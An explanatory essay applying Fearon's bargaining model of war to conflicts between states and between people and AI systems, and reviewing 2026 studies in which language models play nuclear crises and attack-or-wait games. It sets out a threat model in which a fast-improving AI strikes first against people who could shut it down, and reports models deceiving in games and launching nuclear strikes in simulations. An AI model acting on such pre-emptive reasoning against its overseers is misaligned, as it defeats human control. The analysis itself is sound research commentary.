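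Models also disagreed about whether announcements were binding or mere talk, and the resulting gaps in their payoffs appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. An agent that keeps its promises can therefore lose badly if it assumes that every other agent does the same. Models have probably become better at deceit since o3's victories. In November 2026, *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) reported that models playing Blood on the Clocktower, a game with a secret team of villains, could now coordinate a conspiracy but were still limited in planning over a long game.

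## Crises in which either side can use force

When talks between two governments fail, they may go to war. War is then each side's outside option, as the dealer's $100 is for the bicycle seller, but war destroys some of what the two sides want.

### What both sides save by not fighting

The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that because war is costly, there can be peaceful settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose two states, A and B, both want a territory worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability 0.7 and the winner takes everything, but the war costs each side 0.1. Fighting is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to A and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to B. Any peaceful split that gives A between 0.6 and 0.8 is better for both than fighting.

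The bargaining range is as wide as the two sides' costs of war added together, because the parties save those costs by not fighting. Game Theory 101's *The Algebraic Bargaining Model of War* points out that such a range exists whenever war is costly, whatever each side's chance of winning. This raises the question of why states ever fight.

Who has to concede depends on what each side already holds. If A holds 0.7 of the territory, neither side gains by attacking. If A holds only 0.5, it would rather fight than accept that division, so B has to give up at least 0.1 to prevent a war. Conceding is in B's interest because it leaves B with up to 0.4, while a war would be worth only 0.2 to B.

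### A much stronger side

Now suppose A would win a war with probability 0.95 and each side loses 0.05 by fighting. Fighting is then worth 0.90 to A and nothing to B, so both would accept any settlement that gives A a share between 0.90 and 1. A still gains by settling, but it can insist on nearly everything. The table shows what B would keep under different ways of settling.

| How they settle | B's share if A wins with probability 0.7 | B's share if A wins with probability 0.95 |
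|---|---|---|
| A makes a single final offer | 0.20 | 0 |
| They divide the savings evenly | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| B makes a single final offer | 0.40 | 0.10 |

So a strong optimizer that is also far more powerful has a reason to avoid war, but not much reason to be generous. Its reason to avoid war can also disappear if A benefits from the war itself. Suppose destroying B would be worth an extra 0.1 to A, because B could never threaten it again. Fighting would then be worth 1 to A, and B would have to surrender everything to prevent it. If the extra benefit were any larger, no division of the territory would satisfy A.

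### Why rational sides may still fight

One of Fearon's explanations for war is that each side hides how much it is willing to suffer. In the earlier case where A wins with probability 0.7, suppose A thinks there is an 80 percent chance that war would do 0.2 of damage to B and a 20 percent chance that it would do only 0.1. If A demands 0.8, B will accept either way. If A demands 0.9, B will fight if the damage would be only 0.1. Since A expects 0.6 from war, demanding 0.9 gives it an expected 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84. This is more than the certain 0.8, so A rationally takes a 20 percent risk of war. B can't prevent this by announcing that it is ready to fight, because it would say so even if it weren't. A reputation for stubbornness is valuable for the same reason.

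Another explanation for war is that a side can't always make a believable promise to honor a deal later. Suppose the territory yields 1 this year and 1 next year, and the winner of a war keeps it for both. B would win a war today with probability 0.7, but A is growing stronger, and by next year B's chance will be only 0.1. Fighting today is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 to B, after subtracting 0.1 for the damage of fighting. If B waits, a war next year will be worth nothing to it, and A will be able to take everything. B would then get at most 1 in total, even if A handed over the whole territory this year. Both would prefer a deal that gave B 1.4 over the two years, but A would have no reason to honor it next year, so B attacks now.

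An advantage from striking first can have the same effect. If A would win with probability 0.85 by striking first, and B with probability 0.45, a first strike is worth 0.75 to A and 0.35 to B. These values add up to more than 1, so no split is better for both than striking first.

Fearon also considered prizes that the sides can't divide, such as a throne. If A gets the throne, B would rather fight, and if B gets it, A would. A payment could solve this. So could a lottery in which A wins with probability 0.7, since it would give both sides the same odds as a war without the costs. But the loser would have to accept the result, and for this kind of reason Robert Powell later argued that indivisible prizes are a commitment problem.

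The model assumes that two sides with the same information will agree about who is likely to win. Jonathan Kirshner objects that sports pundits have the same information and still make different predictions. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.7 and B puts its own at 0.6, A wants at least 0.6 of the territory and B wants at least 0.5. Those shares add up to more than the whole territory, so the two sides will fight even though neither is hiding anything.

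### Bargaining between people and AI systems

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) applied this model to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human capabilities. He argues that information failures and commitment problems are especially likely between AI systems and people. People find it hard to measure what an AI system can do or to interpret its internal workings. The two sides may also analyze the same information differently, which is a more severe form of Kirshner's problem.

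An AI system that is improving quickly resembles the rising state in the example above. People who can still shut it down have a reason to do so early, since they can't rely on its promises about what it will do once it is stronger. If the system expects this, it has a reason to act first. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* similarly argues that commitment problems between governments, in particular, create a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

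In 2024, Peter Salib and Goldstein proposed giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts, in order to make peace more valuable. Suppose A in the lopsided example would also lose trade with B worth 0.2 if they fought. Fighting would then be worth 0.70 to A instead of 0.90, so B could keep as much as 0.30. But their basic model treats humanity as a single player facing a single AI system. People who disagreed about how to treat AI systems would find it harder to make a believable promise.

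One commenter on the introduction to Goldstein's paper doubts that bargaining is the right way to think about the danger. The commenter expects an AI catastrophe to be more like a hurricane, which nobody can negotiate with, than a conflict with a rival. Even if the AI were a rival, negotiation might matter as little to our survival as it does to the survival of ants living among humans. Fearon's arithmetic partly supports the comparison with ants, because the most that B can keep approaches zero as A's chance of winning approaches 1 and A's losses from fighting approach zero. But people might have something to offer that a powerful AI system would lose by fighting, as in the trade example.

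*A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that advanced AI systems might also be able to make credible commitments that humans can't. For instance, two such systems could simulate a war between them and bind themselves to accept the result. But either could also use this ability to bind itself to an excessive demand, which is the danger in Kokotajlo's commitment races.

### A nuclear crisis with eight ways to concede

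In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, tested whether language models concede in a crisis. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. All three models are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, which made 21 games and 329 turns.

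Every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then publicly signaled what it would do and chose an action, which didn't have to match the signal. Both sides acted at the same time. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. The models saw a description of each action but not the number, from −95 to 1,000, that Payne had assigned to it. Eight of the actions were concessions, and the mildest was "symbolic gestures of restraint".

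No model chose any of the eight. The most accommodating action any model took was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which made up 6.9 percent of choices. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), an article about the study, Payne writes that the models reduced violence but would "never actually give ground".

That conclusion depends partly on how the actions are labeled. A state that advances and then returns to its starting positions gives up something it had gained, which is a concession even if the menu lists the action under another category. The same action concedes nothing when a state has no gains to give up, as when Claude opened one game with it.

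Deadlines seemed to change the results dramatically. The table shows how many games each model won, leaving out those it played against itself.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was usually restrained and lost every game. With a deadline, it won 75 percent of games and reached the level of tactical nuclear strikes in all of them. When it was behind on the final turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

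A strong optimizer might have done the same. The side with more territory on turn 15 would get all the deposits, so a narrow defeat was as bad as a crushing one, and GPT-5.2 had nothing to lose by gambling. Political scientists call it "gambling for resurrection" when leaders keep fighting because defeat would mean exile or death.

The effect of the deadlines is less certain than the win rates suggest. If deadlines made no difference, a gap as large as 0 of 4 versus 6 of 8 would still occur by chance about 6 percent of the time. The games with deadlines also had different stories, including an imminent nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the stories.

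Threats rarely made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level moves. Many of these moves were only alerts or threats, although Payne's article links the 25 percent to the use of tactical weapons. For moves at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike, the paper gives a rate of 18 percent in one place and 14 percent (4 of 28) in another. To judge whether the threats worked, one would also need to know how often opponents de-escalated after conventional moves. A threat can also succeed by stopping an opponent from going further, even if nobody retreats.

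### Whether a concession could have paid

Payne offers two possible explanations for the unused concessions. Training may have taught the models to escalate but not to capitulate, or the models may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. Given the rules of the simulation, conceding may also have been a bad move.

A side won outright if it led by 5 points of territory, and otherwise the side with more territory at the end won. Each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, with some adjustments for nuclear weapons. A side that conceded therefore lost territory unless its opponent conceded at least as much. Conceding could help only indirectly, by persuading the opponent to hold back later or by sparing some of the side's own forces. Returning to the starting positions offered similar benefits and lost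 less territory.

Fearon's bargaining range exists because war destroys something that both sides value. Payne's simulation lacks this reason to settle. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but the damage didn't count in the final result. One side's territorial gain was always the other's loss, so there was no surplus to share, and the sides had no way to sign an agreement. In the calmest game, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling and finished only 0.48 points apart, but one still won under the rules.

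GPT-5.2 did concede in another sense. In the games without a deadline, it repeatedly chose milder actions than its opponents and lost territory as a result. Its reasoning gave keeping the nuclear risk low as the aim. Payne's scoring counted this simply as losing, but a government that would rather lose a border region than risk a nuclear war might well do the same, and in Fearon's model that would be a rational concession.

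The prompts discouraged concessions too. In one scenario, the models were told that "backing down or appearing weak" would make allies reconsider their commitments. In another, an established power was told that backing down would trigger challenges around the world. A third included a warning that a side that failed to strike first faced "certain destruction". When a model wrote that it couldn't risk looking weak, it may only have been following its prompt.

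Payne responds to the general worry about priming by pointing out that the models behaved very differently from one another when given the same briefings. This is good evidence that the briefings didn't determine everything. But none of the models conceded, and the differences between them can't rule out that the prompts or the rules caused this.

Random accidents also pushed the games toward escalation. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the software had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps higher. Accidents never made an action milder, which critics of the study consider biased. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. All-out nuclear war happened three times, and Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning and a campaign of tactical strikes, and accidents turned both into attacks on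 cities.

Only the side that had the accident knew about it, and no model told its opponent that an escalation was unintended. Accidents may therefore have provoked further escalation. But they can't directly explain why nobody conceded, because the software changed only nuclear-level choices. Researchers could test the other explanations by subtracting points for destruction and letting the two sides agree on a border. If the models still conceded nothing, their training would be a more convincing explanation.

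### Attack or do nothing

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, ran 320 games of a simpler kind, in which peace had some value, with GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model. In each period, two agents simultaneously choose whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. An agent does best if it attacks while the other does nothing, followed by mutual peace, then mutual attack, and does worst if it does nothing while the other attacks.

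In the basic version, the agents didn't know how many periods there would be. Chupilkin then added public messages, added a third agent, or told the agents there would be exactly ten periods. Each model played 20 games under each condition. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in war. Most of the figures for individual models are calculated from the differences and averages he reports.

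| Model | Basic game | Public messages | Three agents | Known end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini | 90% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 30% | 95% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| All four | 65% | 42.5% | 81.3% | 100% |

When both agents know the game ends after the tenth period, a standard argument favors attacking in the first. In the tenth period there is no future to protect, so each agent does better by attacking, regardless of what the other does. If both expect an attack in the tenth period, each has a reason to attack in the ninth, and so on back to the first. Some models wrote out this argument in their private reasoning, and 60 of the 80 games with a known end went to war immediately.

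Chupilkin concludes that messages reduced war by letting agents signal their intentions and reciprocate, but the timing of the wars makes this doubtful. Agents couldn't read each other's messages until the second period, yet 51 of the 52 wars in the basic game and 33 of the 34 wars in the game with messages began in the first. Games that got past the first period almost always stayed peaceful, with or without messages. Nearly all of the reduction therefore came before anyone had read a message. Perhaps the agents expected that being able to talk would make peace last, or the mention of public messages made the game look like a test of cooperation.

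The prompt also didn't specify whether payoffs add up over the periods. If only the final outcome counts, attacking is always the better choice. If payoffs accumulate, a long peace may be worth more than one successful attack. GPT-5 often reasoned as if only the final outcome counted, and Claude Sonnet as if payoffs accumulated, so the large gap between their war rates may partly reflect different interpretations of the rules. The game also couldn't test whether the agents would compromise, only whether they would show restraint, because neither could offer the other anything.

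### An opponent who cannot strike back

A model's willingness to use force can also depend on the language it reasons in. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country against an opponent that couldn't retaliate. Each model made one decision, in the last round of a game over a resource. This is the most extreme version of Fearon's lopsided case, since a nuclear launch would destroy the opponent and guarantee victory without any loss to the stronger side.

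The table shows how often three of the models launched, first in English and then in Japanese. There were 30 runs for each figure.

| Model | Losing badly | Level | Far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97%, 90% | 93%, 17% | 40%, 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90%, 43% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 93% | 100%, 97% |

The country that was far ahead would have won anyway, so it had no need to launch. But when Claude Opus 4.6 held back while losing badly, it accepted a defeat it could have avoided. It did so because of a moral objection and gained nothing in return. In one such case it wrote, in Japanese, that "a nation that chooses genocide to win is not qualified for victory". A strong optimizer could do the same if its goals included sparing the other side.

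In another test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 far ahead, Touchent kept the prompt in English but specified the language of the reasoning. The model launched in 93 percent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese. It had launched in 40 percent of English runs without an instruction about reasoning language, so adding one sentence telling it to reason in English more than doubled the launch rate, even though the conflict was the same.

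GPT-5.2 launched almost every time in Touchent's test, although it had been the most restrained model in Payne's games without a deadline. Touchent always placed the model in the final round and told it that its leadership "expects you to WIN". The contrast fits Payne's finding that GPT-5.2 becomes much more aggressive when it has no later turn to recover in.

### Real countries and missing options

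In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) had eight models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in 3,604 games about American attempts to acquire Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt raised the possibility of American coercion. Emphasizing international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back close to its usual level.

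The United States acquired Greenland peacefully in only 1.9 percent of the games that Adl and Williams counted as clean. Denmark and Greenland may have preferred to keep the island, so this figure doesn't show that the models were unwilling to compromise. It also leaves out agreements like the real one of 1951, which gave the United States extensive military access without ownership.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. They recommended threatening or using nuclear force in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model, but recommended using it in less than 2 percent. GPT-5.2 was one of the eight, so it almost never recommended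 a launch in these scenarios, although it almost always launched in Touchent's game.

Framing had a modest effect. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike clearly raised the rate of nuclear recommendations for three models, by 4.1 to 8.3 percentage points. The choice of country mattered more. Models recommended nuclear threats or use 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and about 10 percent when advising the United States.

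The answers were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. In a tournament of 21 games, it is easy to mistake this kind of variation for a model's character.

In the arms-control scenarios, the models could only cooperate with an agreement or refuse. GLM-4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused about 70 percent of the time. In a sample of only three scenarios, the researchers added a "None of the above" option that let the models propose something else. The models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. This suggests that some models that seem to refuse a compromise would offer one if they could propose their own terms.
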